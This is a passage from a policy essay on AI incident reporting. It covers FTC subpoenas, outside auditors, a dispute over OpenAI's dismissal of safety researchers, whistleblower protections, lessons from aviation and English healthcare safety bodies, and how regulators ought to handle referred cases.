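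The FTC, the US consumer regulator, can demand documents and testimony that no user, journalist or aviation-style reporting body could get. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) said in October that the agency had ordered both companies to hand over documents, reportedly including records of safety incidents. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) described demands for testimony later that month. But the FTC is looking for breaches of consumer law, so anything an engineer writes down may become evidence against the company, and lawyers will probably want to review the next incident report before anyone sends it.

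Outside auditors could make up for some of the independent body's lack of access. In September 2026 a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be in place before they have a standard to audit against. The companies will also hire their own auditors, which is the kind of conflict the Review was concerned about.

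An auditor with access to the complaints file could still learn a lot from a small sample. If a company has mishandled 5% of its serious complaints, an auditor who picks 60 of them at random and traces what happened to each has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mishandled case. The check is useless if the company picks the 60. The public will also learn little unless the auditors publish their findings or have to give them to a regulator.

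### When the person reporting works for the company

Someone who reports a fault from inside an AI company may know far more than any user, but can lose their job for reporting it. Mesh patients, by contrast, did not work for the doctors who dismissed them.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an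 outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the company investigated and judged the case itself and holds the evidence. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can raise a real safety concern and also improperly share a document. Even without knowing who is right, other employees can be discouraged from raising concerns if they are unsure whether the same thing could happen to them.

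Existing law leaves room for that doubt. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess the most serious risks when they take certain concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR. An aviation-style system would remove much of the uncertainty by naming one outside recipient in advance and protecting anyone who reports to it in good faith. The protection should cover the act of reporting, but not theft of trade secrets or publication of dangerous material, and it shouldn't protect the company from the consequences of harm it has caused.

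Staff are also the most likely source of near-miss reports, since users seldom see near misses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries routinely collect these reports, while AI has no widely adopted system for them. An engineer who catches a faulty update an hour before launch has learned something other companies could use, but currently has no obvious place to report it.

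### The case against another body

The Review proposed a Commissioner to avoid creating "another regulatory body in an already crowded field". A person harmed by a chatbot already has at least six places to complain, and a seventh would make things worse unless it took reports on behalf of the others.

Dash made a stronger version of this objection about healthcare. She found that safety bodies in England overlapped and that their investigations produced many recommendations without tangible improvements. One of them, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, is the closest English equivalent of the American aviation system. It investigates without assigning blame, and the law restricts disclosure of what witnesses tell it. DHSC's *Health Bill* (2026), a fact sheet from the health department, sets out a plan to merge the body into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects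 hospitals. The confidentiality rules would stay, and the merger would wait until the regulator's performance had improved.

In a July Commons debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review* (2026), one MP objected that Dash had not made the case for abolishing a body less than three years old. The FAA's experience in 1975 is a reason to take the objection seriously. A nurse may have the same legal protection after the merger but be less willing to admit a mistake to a branch of the inspectorate.

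Defensive reporting is another risk. If companies face penalties for failing to report, their safest course is to report everything in language that admits nothing. That would swamp the office that reads the reports. Voluntary, protected reports tend to be franker, but confidentiality can keep information from the people who were harmed. A woman with a mesh injury, for example, could not obtain the candid account her surgeon gave to a confidential investigator. The aviation system avoids the worst of this by excluding accidents. An AI incident reporting system could do the same, with a confidential channel for staff concerns and near misses, and an ordinary channel for actual harm, with records that an injured person could obtain.

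### A duty to decide

A new office that only receives reports and passes them on would need little more than a form, some analysts and legal protection for reporters. The larger expense would fall on existing regulators, who would have to deal with the cases it referred. If it referred 50 cases a month and each took two people two weeks, a regulator would need about 50 staff to handle them. The office should therefore refer only clusters of related reports and unusually serious cases, and leave the rest to the provider, with an auditor making random checks.

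For each referral, the regulator should have to decide by a fixed date whether to close the case, order tests, require a warning or restrict the product, and publish its reasons. A duty to reply is too weak, because ministers were able to keep "considering" the Commissioner's recommendations for more than two years without refusing them. A refusal would at least have given the families a decision to challenge.

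Deadlines can also do damage, because an official with ten weak reports and 30 days to decide can always meet the deadline by closing the file. The regulator therefore needs to be allowed to postpone a decision, as long as it names the evidence it is waiting for and the date when it will decide again. Somebody outside the regulator should also reread a random sample of the closed files each year and ask the people who sent the reports what has happened to them since.
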